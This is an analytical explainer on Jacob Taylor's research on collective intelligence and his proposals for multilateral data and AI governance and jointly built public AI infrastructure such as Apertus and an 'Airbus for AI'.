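# Jacob Taylor on international AI governance and global cooperation

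## Taylor's research on cooperation and its link to the Sustainable Development Goals

Jacob Taylor is an Australian anthropologist and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He studies how groups solve problems together, and since 2023 he has written about how countries could cooperate on artificial intelligence. He played rugby sevens for Australia, earned a doctorate in anthropology at Oxford for research on professional rugby players in China, and spent several years in Beijing. According to his Brookings biography, he was also a consulting scientist on a program to develop an "AI teammate" for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He did that work in 2019 and 2020, according to his CV, just before he joined Brookings. He has held a visiting post at the Australian National University since 2018, and in 2025 he became a fellow of the Public AI Network, which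 works on publicly accountable AI.

Taylor has made two proposals about AI. In 2023 and 2024, he argued for multilateral rules on data and AI. Multilateralism is cooperation among many states through common rules and institutions, such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. In 2025, he and Joshua Tan proposed that middle powers build and own AI infrastructure together. Middle powers are countries such as Japan, Canada and Australia, which have substantial economic and technical capacity but cannot individually match the United States or China. The gap is widest in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers first pretrain a general base model, which is costly, and then post-train it for particular uses. Both stages require compute, the chips and data centers on which developers train and run models.

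Taylor came to questions of AI governance and global cooperation from research on collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. At Brookings he applied this research to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, health, climate and other matters that all 193 UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. His evidence comes from simulated agents, rugby teams and working groups of experts, so his findings may not fully apply to governments.

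### Two agents on a ring

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, start from a finding in psychology that, across 1,356 groups, members' skill at reading other people strongly predicted how well the group did on a test of collective intelligence. They thought the field lacked a mathematical account of how individuals' abilities turn into group performance, so they built a simulation to provide one.

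The simulation uses active inference, a theory that originated in neuroscience. The theory holds that an organism continually estimates the hidden state of its surroundings and acts to reduce the gap between what it expects and what it senses. "Free energy" measures that gap.

The simulated world is a ring of 60 cells with two agents on it. At each step, an agent stays put or moves one cell. It has no direct information about where it is. It gets one bit from a chemical sensor, which is more likely to read 1 near food, and it can detect how far away the other agent is and which way that agent last moved. Agent A has a very good sensor (0.99 on a scale from 0.01 to 0.99) and Agent B has a very bad one (0.05). Each agent has two equally appealing targets, one shared and one its own.

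An agent's "belief" about its position is a probability for each of the 60 cells. For a single agent, free energy is

F = D_KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the agent's set of probabilities, p is what its built-in model of the world implies for a given move and sensor reading, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent computes F for each of its three moves and makes the one with the lowest value relative to its targets. Then it revises its probabilities to fit the latest reading.

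To this baseline Kaufmann and colleagues added two abilities. Theory of Mind is the psychologists' term for inferring what others believe and want. In the simulation Agent B has a record of A's targets and observes A's moves. An agent that stays put is probably where it wants to be, so B can estimate A's position, and from the distance between them, its own. A parameter α sets how much weight B gives to this evidence (0.2 for B, and 0 for A, which does not need the help). The other ability, Goal Alignment, changes what both agents pursue:

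desired position = shared goal + (1 − γ) × private goal

The private goal counts as much as the shared one when γ is 0, and not at all when γ is 1, the value used in the simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each combination 180 times, from starting points spread evenly around the ring. They scored the group by treating the pair as one of many identical pairs and measuring how far all the agents were from the food.

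| Abilities | The weak agent | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow, with no clear estimate of its position | Baseline |
| Theory of Mind only | Settles faster | No apparent improvement |
| Goal Alignment only | Slower than with Theory of Mind | Clearly better |
| Both | Overcomes its bad sensor and settles on one target | Best |

In the two middle rows, helping the weak agent did not benefit the group, because both agents still went for shared and private targets about equally often. Aligning the agents' goals did benefit the group, but the weak agent still struggled.

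Part of this result is built in, though. The group score rewards agents for reaching the common food source, and full Goal Alignment removes every other aim, so a better score is to be expected. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that alignment arises from the interaction of the agents, without outside incentives. That is a fair description of the agents' moves but much less so of their goals, because the modelers assigned the shared target and set γ to its maximum by hand. They left how shared goals could emerge to future work.

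That missing step is most of the problem for anyone interested in states. Each agent has correct information about which goals the two share, and neither can bluff. Agent A loses nothing by giving up its private target, since the shared one is just as attractive, and neither agent can gain by letting the other do the work. Governments conceal their aims, suffer politically at home for concessions and sometimes break promises. The two-agent model leaves all of this out, so it cannot show that states would cooperate, or what would make them. It can show the narrower point that understanding a partner and sharing a goal with that partner are separate abilities with separate effects. Kaufmann and colleagues seem appropriately cautious in calling the exercise exploratory, as does a later review, *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*, in treating the model as a potential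 workbench for simulating collective intelligence.

They also warn that more social perception is not always better. An agent that leans too heavily on its partner may copy a confident mistake. Their real-world parallel is basketball, where novices spend attention on tracking their own teammates and experts spend it on the game. (The simulation itself offers thinner support here: when they raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, the pattern of results stayed much the same.)

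### Action, bonding and ritual

Taylor presented a broader version of the argument to policymakers in *The SDGs will need action, bonding, and ritual*, a 2022 Brookings essay. He argues that action starts collective intelligence, bonding sustains it, and ritual scales it up.

Action comes first because living things learn by doing. An outfielder, for example, guesses roughly where the ball will land, runs toward that spot and corrects on the way. In Taylor's view, the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are bad at learning this way because states designed them to align national interests, and they move too slowly on climate and poverty. Philanthropies, companies and cities are quicker, but nobody coordinates them. Bonding gives each member of a group reliable access to the others' support and knowledge, so Taylor wants global efforts to grow out of close-knit teams with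 looser ties between them. Large populations use ritual to mark the behavior they value. Taking the Olympics as his model, Taylor proposes an "SDG Olympics" in which municipalities would compete on verifiable measures of progress.

Bonding is the part Taylor has tested. In *Social Bonds and Exercise*, Davis, Taylor and Cohen (2015) tested whether a cue to existing team bonds improves performance. On different days, 25 players from Oxford University's rugby club warmed up for six minutes alone, beside a teammate following the same metronome beat, or beside a teammate following a different beat. Each player then ran a strenuous five-set endurance test by himself. The players averaged 252.5 seconds after the synchronized warm-up and 259.1 after the unsynchronized one, a statistically significant difference. After warming up alone they averaged 256.7 seconds, which was not significantly slower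 than the synchronized time. Moving in step may therefore have sped the players up, or moving out of step may have slowed them down, and Davis and colleagues allow that both may have happened.

In a companion experiment in the same paper, Davis and colleagues had 68 people, mostly strangers to each other, row on machines for half an hour and then decide how much of £5 to put into a common fund. Here, rowing in time made no difference to how much people gave, but rowing harder increased it. The average gift was £3.65 after moderate exercise and £2.65 after light exercise.

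In his doctoral thesis, *When the team clicks*, Taylor (2018) studied professional players in China using ethnography, surveys and field experiments. "Team click" is his name for the visceral feeling of a team performing at its best together. Players who thought the team had performed well reported more click, and those who reported more click also reported stronger bonds. In a preprint, *Social bonding through joint action*, Taylor and Emma Cohen found the same pattern at a national tournament.

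In the Chinese data, the proposed effect is that success leads to bonding. The policy essay's argument also depends on bonding leading to success. Taylor's own evidence for this is the 25-player study, and a larger literature in sport psychology finds an association between cohesion and performance. But the members of these teams trained together and wanted the same result, which makes them very different from the parties to a treaty negotiation. The essay supports its claims about ritual with analogies but no data.

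### 17 Rooms

The closest these ideas have come to a policy trial is 17 Rooms, a program that Brookings and The Rockefeller Foundation launched in September 2018, just before the UN General Assembly. Taylor joined two years later, has since led the drafting of several of its reports with the economist John McArthur, and is now its co-chair. In his 2022 essay, he describes the program as an experiment in action and bonding.

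Taylor and McArthur (2021), in *A new approach to spurring action for the Sustainable Development Goals*, describe the procedure, which has one working group, or Room, for each goal. Organizers and moderators first pick a topic within the goal and a suitable mix of people. Each Room meets to draft ideas for action, then studies the other Rooms' drafts, trades comments with them and looks for overlaps. All the Rooms present their main points in a quick round of talks, and each then pursues its own plan with some help from the organizers.

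The central rule is that an action should be "big enough to matter and small enough to get done" within 12 to 18 months. Taylor and McArthur argue that groups find it hard to deliberate over a ten-year plan and are too busy to take on much this month, but can commit to a step that fits the next annual budget. If a Room concludes that some powerful outsider ought to act, its members have to ask what they can do to bring that about. Members set aside their institutions' agendas and talk under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear without attributing it.

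That last condition limits how much diplomats can learn from 17 Rooms, because a negotiator who set aside their institution's agenda would have no authority to agree to anything.

McArthur and Taylor (2022), in *Rejuvenating the Sustainable Development Goals through shared action*, report more than 300 participants that year, in Rooms of 10 to 20, with a live hearing before the UN Deputy Secretary-General. One Room drew up a 12-month strategy for presenting policies on insect-based food and animal feed to the African Union. Another worked on a prototype data cooperative in South Asia. Their best example of exchange between Rooms began in 2018, when the education Room proposed a bigger role for schools in climate action and several climate Room members joined in after hearing the idea. The education Room then worked on other things for three years, until new members returned to the idea in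 2022 and drafted a global action plan.

This account comes from the organizers, like nearly everything known about the program's effects. IISD, a sustainable development institute, summarized the 2022 round but did not evaluate it. The Rockefeller Foundation reports a network of more than 1,000 practitioners a year, but such figures only count people, meetings and documents. Nobody in these accounts compares what a Room achieved with what the same people would have done without it. Some of the larger numbers are projections, such as a cut of over 25 percent in farmers' direct costs from insect-based products.

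The organizers have also moved away from the original design. Brookings' *17 Rooms* synthesis report explains that in 2024 they replaced the main annual program's search for next steps with a search for "big ideas" for 2030, and ran seven Rooms instead of 17. The outputs were mostly policy memos and op-eds. The 2026 theme is new methods of implementation. According to Brookings' current *17 Rooms* page, over 70 communities in more than two dozen countries have tried 17 Rooms-X, a local version that keeps the older procedure.

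### Where AI comes in

In March 2025 Taylor set out a research program in *It's time for collective intelligence*, a Brookings commentary that followed an online roundtable of more than 40 researchers and development practitioners. He suggests that the science of collective intelligence could guide policy this century as economics did in the last, and he divides its uses for the SDGs into three domains.

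Researchers have studied teams and networks more than any of the other domains. Psychologists measure a group's general ability with a statistic called the "c-factor", which parallels the g-factor for individuals and predicts performance across a range of laboratory tasks. Taylor wants a similar measure for partnerships of governments, companies and charities. But he and his co-authors had pointed out an obstacle in 2021. Many of the laboratory groups consist of strangers who work together for a few hours, and social perceptiveness may matter less in lasting teams with more at stake.

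The next domain is trade-offs between the goals, as when a program against poverty raises carbon emissions. Researchers at the roundtable proposed computer models of these trade-offs. Practitioners replied that the models need local data, and that policies in the poorest countries are often too new for the links to show up in the data.

AI has its largest role in the remaining domain, scaling, which means taking a solution that works in one place to others. Generative AI can summarize and combine the deliberations of large groups, and the participants hoped it could help organize what different communities have learned. They insisted that such systems should support human decisions and leave room for trust and belonging. They also called for a global body to assess evidence on collective behavior, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science.

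By August the focus had moved from using AI to building it. In *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem*, Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and funders who want AI for public benefit face two poor options. They can spend heavily on "sovereign AI", meaning their own chips, energy and base models, with no clear path to matching the American and Chinese giants. Or they can fund small, scattered "AI for good" projects, many of them without a clear problem to solve. They think neither option would reduce a few companies' control over AI.

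Their first principle is to treat AI as a social technology. Models are pretrained on human writing, refined with human feedback and tuned further through daily use, so the people who contribute deserve protection and a fair share of the value. The second is to make AI loyal to human agency, with AI agents acting as fiduciaries for a person, team or community, much as a lawyer must serve a client. Taylor's work on human-AI teamwork, under the names "vibe teaming" and "context-maxxing", also falls under this principle. The proposed technology for applying it is the "LocalM", a small language model that a community trains on its own data and governs itself. Communities could pool their LocalMs through trusts or cooperatives, using privacy-preserving methods that keep the underlying data local.

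The third principle is to coordinate around a few large applications. Taylor and colleagues suggest a regional or global green-energy trading platform on which LocalMs would check carbon data from the ground up. They also suggest public services that draw on sensitive personal and government records without gathering them in one place. To build these applications, they want an "Airbus for AI", a public–private consortium of middle powers' national AI labs, named after the European aircraft maker.

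The principles conflict on cost. Taylor and colleagues call LocalMs inexpensive and technically feasible, and much of the appeal of LocalMs is that building them doesn't require competing with the AI giants. But they also say the large applications need high-end compute, data and talent on a scale that calls for a consortium of countries. They give no budget and report no test of a LocalM against a frontier model. Two of the four also disclose ties to tools the commentary presents as examples: Thomas Kehler co-founded Common Good AI, and Sandy Pentland leads Deliberation.io.

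## Shared rules: multilateral governance of data and AI

Taylor developed his first proposal with Shiro Armstrong, an economist at the Australian National University, in a discussion paper for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry. Armstrong and Taylor (2024) argue in *Multilateral Governance for the Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence* that data and AI create a growing share of the world's economic value but lack multilateral rules. Countries are writing their own rules, and Armstrong and Taylor fear that this will lead to three entrenched blocs, around the United States and its allies, China, and the European Union. They want governments to agree on shared principles that still leave each country room to regulate in its own way.

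### The economics of shared data

Any number of firms can use the same dataset or program at once. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Armstrong and Taylor cite a 2020 article on it by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. Because data is nonrival, keeping it from people who could use it wastes value, whether a technology firm hoards it or a government stops it at the border.

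Armstrong and Taylor say that data and software have "public good features". Neither is a pure public good like street lighting, though, because a firm or a government can easily keep people from using data.

In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $5 million building a database of shipping records. The database is worth $6 million to the firm and $3 million to each of four other firms, two at home and two abroad. Copying it costs almost nothing.

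| Who uses the database | Total value | Value minus the cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms | $18 million | $13 million |
| The owner and the two other domestic firms | $12 million | $7 million |
| The owner alone | $6 million | $1 million |

A rule that keeps the data in the country destroys $6 million of value. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented more than $6 million of harm to privacy or security. But governments have little reason to count the losses their rules cause foreign firms. An international agreement can help ensure that they do.

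Forcing the owner to share could leave it worse off than if it had never built the database. It makes a profit of only $1 million when it keeps the database to itself, and recipients of the free data could take more than $1 million of its business. Armstrong and Taylor recognize this dilemma, and want policies that open up flows of data and software while rewarding innovation and guarding against risks.

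By their figures, the digital economy makes up more than 15 percent of global GDP and grew two and a half times as fast as the physical economy over the previous decade. They expect generative AI to speed up this growth, because its models can serve as the base for new industries, but also to add risks such as deepfakes, biased algorithms and dependence on computing systems whose failure would affect everyone at once. Since slowing AI in one country would not remove the risks from others, they look for an international answer.

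### Concentration, localization and exclusion

Armstrong and Taylor name three obstacles to common rules: concentrated power, protectionism and the exclusion of poorer people and countries. Taylor had used nearly the same list in an October 2023 essay for *East Asia Forum Quarterly*, "Concentration, localization, and exclusion in Asian AI governance". He followed it in December with "Everyone wins with better Asian AI governance".

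A few firms in two countries hold most of the power in AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cite estimates of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Open Forum's *AI in Asia*, an East Asia Forum editorial that discusses Taylor's October essay, argues that competition may not correct this because the high cost of entry favors firms that are already large, and each government wants its own companies to lead for security reasons. Taylor proposes lowering the barriers for smaller firms in Asia by giving them access to data from across the region. Armstrong and Taylor also propose publicly guaranteed digital systems that large and small firms can use on equal terms.

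The form of protectionism that most concerns Taylor is data localization, meaning rules that require companies to store or process data inside the country where they collected it. He proposes regional cooperation to keep data moving across borders under proper regulation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests where to draw the line. Governments would keep control of sensitive material such as military communications and medical records, but not of employment statistics or business registrations. Australia and the EU each have a digital agreement with Singapore that restricts unjustified localization in roughly this way. (Companies that sell digital services across borders have an obvious interest in this argument.)

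The remedies for localization and concentration can work against each other. Free data flows would help a small software firm in Jakarta, but they would also let the largest platforms collect data everywhere, and those platforms have the most compute to exploit it. Many of them are already in the region. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* lists a $1 billion data center that Google promised Thailand in 2024 and a $2.2 billion Microsoft investment in Malaysia, with Huawei and Alibaba spending on a similar scale. Opening borders to data without a strong competition policy might therefore worsen concentration. Armstrong seems aware of this risk, since he includes competition policy among the subjects that regional digital agreements have to cover in Open Forum's *Avoiding a fractured digital global economy*.

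Armstrong and Taylor note that 2.6 billion people, a third of the world's population, were offline in 2023. Women, indigenous people and rural residents were overrepresented among them. To address this exclusion, Taylor proposed in 2023 financing and regulatory help for communities that the digital economy had left out. This is the least contentious of his remedies, but somebody has to pay for it, and the free flow of data does little for people without a connection.

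### Digital public infrastructure as groundwork

Armstrong and Taylor put much of their hope in digital public infrastructure (DPI), publicly guaranteed digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that others can build on. A digital identity system lets a bank check who a new customer is, a shared payment system lets customers of any bank pay any shop, and a data exchange lets a person's records move between agencies.

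Inside a country, DPI could reduce concentration and exclusion, because a start-up would not need to build its own payment network to compete with a large company. Armstrong and Taylor think it could "potentially" do the same between countries, and that its spread could give multilateral AI governance a stronger foundation. They are less clear about how. Presumably, governments that connect their systems would have to agree on common rules for privacy and security, and could then extend those rules and working relationships to AI.

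That last step is the weakest in the argument. Two countries that link their payment systems must agree on how to handle fraud and failed transfers, but they don't have to agree on which AI models to allow, who should test them or what to do when a developer breaks the rules. The connection between DPI and AI is new even within countries. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure*, found relatively little discussion of how the two could strengthen each other.

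DPI may not even bring countries closer to agreement on data if governments now build these systems to national designs. *Digital Public Infrastructure at a Turning Point* (Samdub 2025) traces the idea from early openness, through global popularity, to localization today. DPI's effect on competition is also in dispute. In a white paper for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2025), Julian Morris studies identity and payment systems in India, Brazil, Estonia, the United States and elsewhere, and concludes that government-led projects can reach many people quickly but often stifle competition and politicize decisions.

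Taylor kept working on DPI in 2025 but turned to other uses for it. His Brookings publications that year deal with equality, fragile states and cash transfers to people in extreme poverty.

### Which institutions should do the work

Armstrong and Taylor credit existing bodies with considerable progress. They point to the World Trade Organization's talks on e-commerce among willing members, and to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese concept that the G7 and G20 have taken up. They want governments to continue with this work, but add that "engagement alone is not sufficient". (In 2025 Taylor turned from rules to shared infrastructure.)

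They look to Asia and the Pacific for new approaches. They suggest linking DPI and AI in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and in trade agreements such as RCEP, which joins ASEAN members with China, Japan and others. Australia, Japan and Singapore would use their influence to encourage dialogue among China, India, Indonesia and the United States. Membership is a problem because the United States belongs only to APEC and India belongs to none of the three, although both attend wider summits that ASEAN hosts.

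Armstrong and Taylor do not mention the UN in their summary of the paper. The omission fits Taylor's earlier complaint that the UN is slow to learn.

The East Asia Forum editorial was more doubtful than Taylor about the major powers. It pointed to the American refusal to end the gridlock at the World Trade Organization, and warned that comprehensive AI rules backed by every important country might be wishful thinking. Armstrong has since become gloomier about trade as well. In a later chapter on the trading system, Armstrong and Sun argue that recent protectionism comes from lasting structural and political shifts.

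Kerry and colleagues, who wrote for Brookings and include Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), see the same crowd of institutions as an advantage. They argue mainly against a central regulator. They think it is premature to create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate the most advanced models, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both urged, because AI changes too fast and touches too many subjects for one institution to handle. They prefer a "network of networks" made up of safety institutes, standards bodies, expert panels and coalitions of governments, because if one part fails, others can carry on, and duplicated efforts serve as experiments in what works.

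Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, which has no central government and whose technical standards are set by loose groups of companies, engineers and other interested parties. They concede that AI raises far more policy questions than those technical standards do, and that open networks also spread harmful information. They also cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points. But the work grows with the number of connections too. Ten institutions can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, and a small, poor government cannot send competent staff to all of them. A network could therefore deepen the exclusion that Taylor wants to reduce, which is perhaps why Kerry and colleagues call for broader access to standards bodies.

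The two proposals conflict less than they first appear, since Armstrong and Taylor do not propose a global regulator either. Whether fragmentation is harmful depends largely on the subject. A company that moves data among ten countries pays directly for every difference between their rules, but in safety testing, several institutes with different methods may well catch more problems than one would. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge takes a middle position. It argues that regional governance outperforms universal frameworks, and looks for "functional equivalence", where different rules do the same job.

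Kerry and colleagues are more pessimistic about great-power politics. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only shallow agreement in bodies that include everyone. They see no broad consensus on military AI without a deal between the United States and China. Middle powers cannot make that deal for them, though they can host the talks Armstrong and Taylor want.

### What has happened since

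Binding national rules have lost ground. In *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, Haggard and McKinney (2026) report that the EU has postponed its main obligations for standalone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A June 2026 US executive order on frontier model security relies on voluntary measures.

Armstrong and Taylor do not discuss the UN, but it has become more active in AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel published its first findings on July 1, 2026, covering seven areas from AI science to human rights. The panel warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be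 too late to act on it. In September it added a brief on how people could lose control of AI agents, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

A shared body of evidence would help any of the institutions Taylor favors, provided governments trust it. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that panels like the UN's need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline when they lose the balance between them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and fears that policies based on its report will leave them out too.

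The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva and closed on July 7, 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for adaptable rules, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. In a Chinese-language round-up for Xinhua, Wang and Chen (2026) report that the General Assembly created the Dialogue as a place for governments and others to talk, and that the next session will be in New York in May 2027. They also report panel member Song Haitao's point that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, which supports Taylor's concern about exclusion. Talks on this scale have not brought the two leading powers together. Later that month, Brookings circulated a background guide titled *A summer of AI summits reveals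 a widening US-China divide* (2026).

ASEAN has come closest to what Armstrong and Taylor proposed. On November 14, 2026, its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which takes effect 180 days later, in mid-May 2027. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Taylor's work cannot have prompted the agreement, because negotiations began in September 2023, a month before his first essay on the subject.

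The members reached agreement partly by letting countries that are ready start on a project, such as freer data flows in one sector, and letting others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, defends this as a way to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. The approach should produce results sooner, but it could leave the least prepared countries outside for years.

The agreement's economic promise looks inflated. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, reports hopes that it will help the region's digital economy reach as much as $2 trillion by 2030, about double what current trends would produce. But Cepeda cites a forecast by Google, Temasek and Bain of $368 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion by 2035. Unless the two estimates measure different things, the digital economy would have to grow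 by more than 50 percent a year to reach $2 trillion by 2030.

The agreement is also an early test of the idea that DPI can lead to common AI rules, since it puts both in one legal text. Gan's candidates for the first projects are digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, none of which is about AI.

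## Shared infrastructure: AI built and governed by a coalition of middle powers

Taylor's second proposal starts from doubt that governments can still achieve cooperation through negotiation. In October 2025 he and Joshua Tan, research director of the digital governance group Metagov, published "Public AI is the new multilateralism", which the Taipei Times carried. They argue that great-power rivalry and structural inequities have paralyzed the UN, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, making it easier for strong countries to coerce weak ones. Meanwhile, a few companies in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen are racing to control the infrastructure of future economies. Taylor and Tan fear that everyone else will have to choose "between dependency and irrelevance".

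In *AI Multilateralism*, a December 2025 workshop paper, Taylor and Tan propose that countries jointly build, own and govern AI infrastructure, from compute and data to models and applications.

Taylor and Tan had sketched the idea for Asia in April, in "Asia needs an AI third way". Open Forum's *Putting the AI into Asia*, an editorial that quotes their essay at length, explains that countries such as Australia, India and Singapore are good at AI applications but rely on the United States or China for the underlying computing. Taylor and Tan wrote that a regional consortium would need operational coherence, talent and a coordinated data policy. The data policy sounds much like the common rules that Taylor and Armstrong had proposed in 2024, so governments building shared infrastructure would still have to negotiate. The doubts about treaties may also be too broad, since ASEAN's binding digital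 agreement of November 2026 suggests that treaties can still work when the great powers are not involved.

Taylor and Tan want the shared infrastructure to be public AI, meaning models and services that are openly accessible, publicly accountable and run for common use. In *AIxMultilateralism* (2026), a podcast from UN Library & Archives Geneva, they argued for treating AI much like highways, electricity grids and public broadcasting. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that publishing a model is not enough. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but few people have the chips to run a large model or the staff to adapt it and keep it online. Tan, Vincent and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running, adapting and maintaining models as well as training them.

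### Apertus and the Public AI Inference Utility

Taylor and Tan's working example is Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the training data covers more than 1,500 languages, and 40 percent of it is not in English.

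Outside Switzerland, the main public access point is the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that runs public models on other organizations' computers. ("Inference" means running a trained model to answer queries.) For the first month it had 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries. The suppliers included Amazon Web Services in Switzerland, Exoscale in Austria, Cudo Compute in Norway, AI Singapore, the Swiss supercomputing center and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure.

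That is a small amount of computing, equal to about 160 chips running around the clock. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* lists one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Amazon's share was 24 chips in Zurich, paid for with about $124,000 in credits over three months, according to *Behind the scenes* (2026), a post on the Utility's website.

*How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes how the Zurich system handles a query. Members of the public use a chat page, while developers' software connects through a separate gateway. A firewall screens the traffic and a login service checks the user's identity. A router then passes the query to a running copy of the model, and the system adds copies as demand grows. The large version of the model needs GPUs, but the small one runs on cheaper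 Intel processors. An Amazon filter blocks prohibited topics.

Another layer spreads queries among the countries, as Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains. When the Apertus team wanted to demonstrate the model on stage in Zurich, the Utility's staff shifted most of the traffic there, including some that had been going to Austria and Germany.

This arrangement shares out the work of answering queries, which is the easiest part to divide. Each query is independent, so a computer in Singapore can answer one without exchanging data with a computer in Austria. Training is much harder to divide because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and Switzerland trained Apertus by itself. The foreign partners lend machines to run the finished model, and the largest of these partners is an American company. Apertus is good evidence that institutions can pool spare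 capacity without a treaty, but much weaker evidence that governments would pay for a model together and agree on how to run it.

Use has been modest. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first week. In November 2025, according to notes from a project meeting, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), the team put active users at 1,534 but considered the number unreliable. By June 2026, Jourdan and colleagues, who include Tan and employees of Amazon and Intel, reported thousands of users a day. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September, but that weaknesses on key tasks make it hard for the model to compete.

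Apertus does best where people don't want to send their material to an outside company. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news site runs it in its own newsroom. Elsewhere it is often the second choice. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026) reports that the firm's chatbot about the city of Zurich runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with an Apertus version alongside.

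The Swiss team is still improving the model. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, accepts images and can reason before it answers, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promises version 2 in "months, not years". The team will also get user feedback, which commercial labs have in abundance. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that this feedback will come from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, who volunteer to share it.

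### An Airbus for AI

Taylor and Tan look to the "Airbus for AI" to close the capability gap with the leading models, because better distribution does not narrow it. A joint laboratory would pretrain a family of open base models and make them freely available. National labs, universities and companies would then post-train them for their own uses.

Tan, rather than Taylor, worked out the detailed design, together with Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, and they thank Taylor for comments. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) model it on how European governments pooled money and expertise from the late 1960s to compete with Boeing. Those governments financed development and committed to buying planes in advance.

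Each country would nominate a national entity, which could be a company such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership. The entities would form a "Public AI Company" to pretrain models, share compute and experts, and sell the results under common branding. At home, each entity would adapt the models to local languages and data, run them in local data centers, and answer to its own public. Tan and colleagues compare these entities to national airlines, which buy Airbus planes and fly them under their own names.

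They leave open the company's legal form, which could be a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, or a federation. They more firmly recommend starting with four labs instead of twenty, avoiding permanent national quotas, and planning for an orderly shutdown if the company fails to deliver. They estimate that a ten-person team could build a first version in three months with existing open models and about $150,000 of compute.

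Finding customers may be harder than building the product. According to figures Tan and colleagues cite, ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent even in France. Tan and colleagues want governments to help by promising to buy the company's services.

Giving away the base models also risks the "dependency cycle" that Taylor and Tan warned of in April, in which large cloud companies capture public investment in open infrastructure because they can turn it into products faster. Those companies could download the consortium's models for free. The partners would then have to make their money from serving and adapting models, where those companies are strongest.

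### Pilots and timetable

In their Taipei Times essay, Taylor and Tan set three tests for choosing joint projects. The data and technology should already be mature, the participants' self-interest should outweigh the burden of cooperating, and citizens and leaders should be able to see the benefit. Taylor and Tan propose pilots in green energy trade, nature valuation and biosecurity monitoring, and a 36-month path for a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners.

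Green energy trade looks like the best fit, because buyers and sellers both gain from cheaper transactions. Biosecurity is less straightforward, because every country benefits from early warning of an outbreak but the country that gives it may suffer travel bans. Nature valuation probably has the most trouble with the first test, because pricing a wetland takes contested judgments as well as data.

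If the 36 months began in December 2025, they would end in December 2028. Pilots that use existing models could meet that date. A new joint base model trained on European public compute would be hard to finish by then, because the EU's first "gigafactories" (large AI data centers) should open only around mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

### The 70 percent claim

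Taylor and Tan say that a joint laboratory would let national labs, universities and companies move up to 70 percent of their pretraining money to post-training, distribution and uses that are in demand. A lab that spends $100 million on pretraining could therefore put $30 million into the joint model and free up to $70 million. They do not derive the figure, and neither does the main text of *Airbus for AI*.

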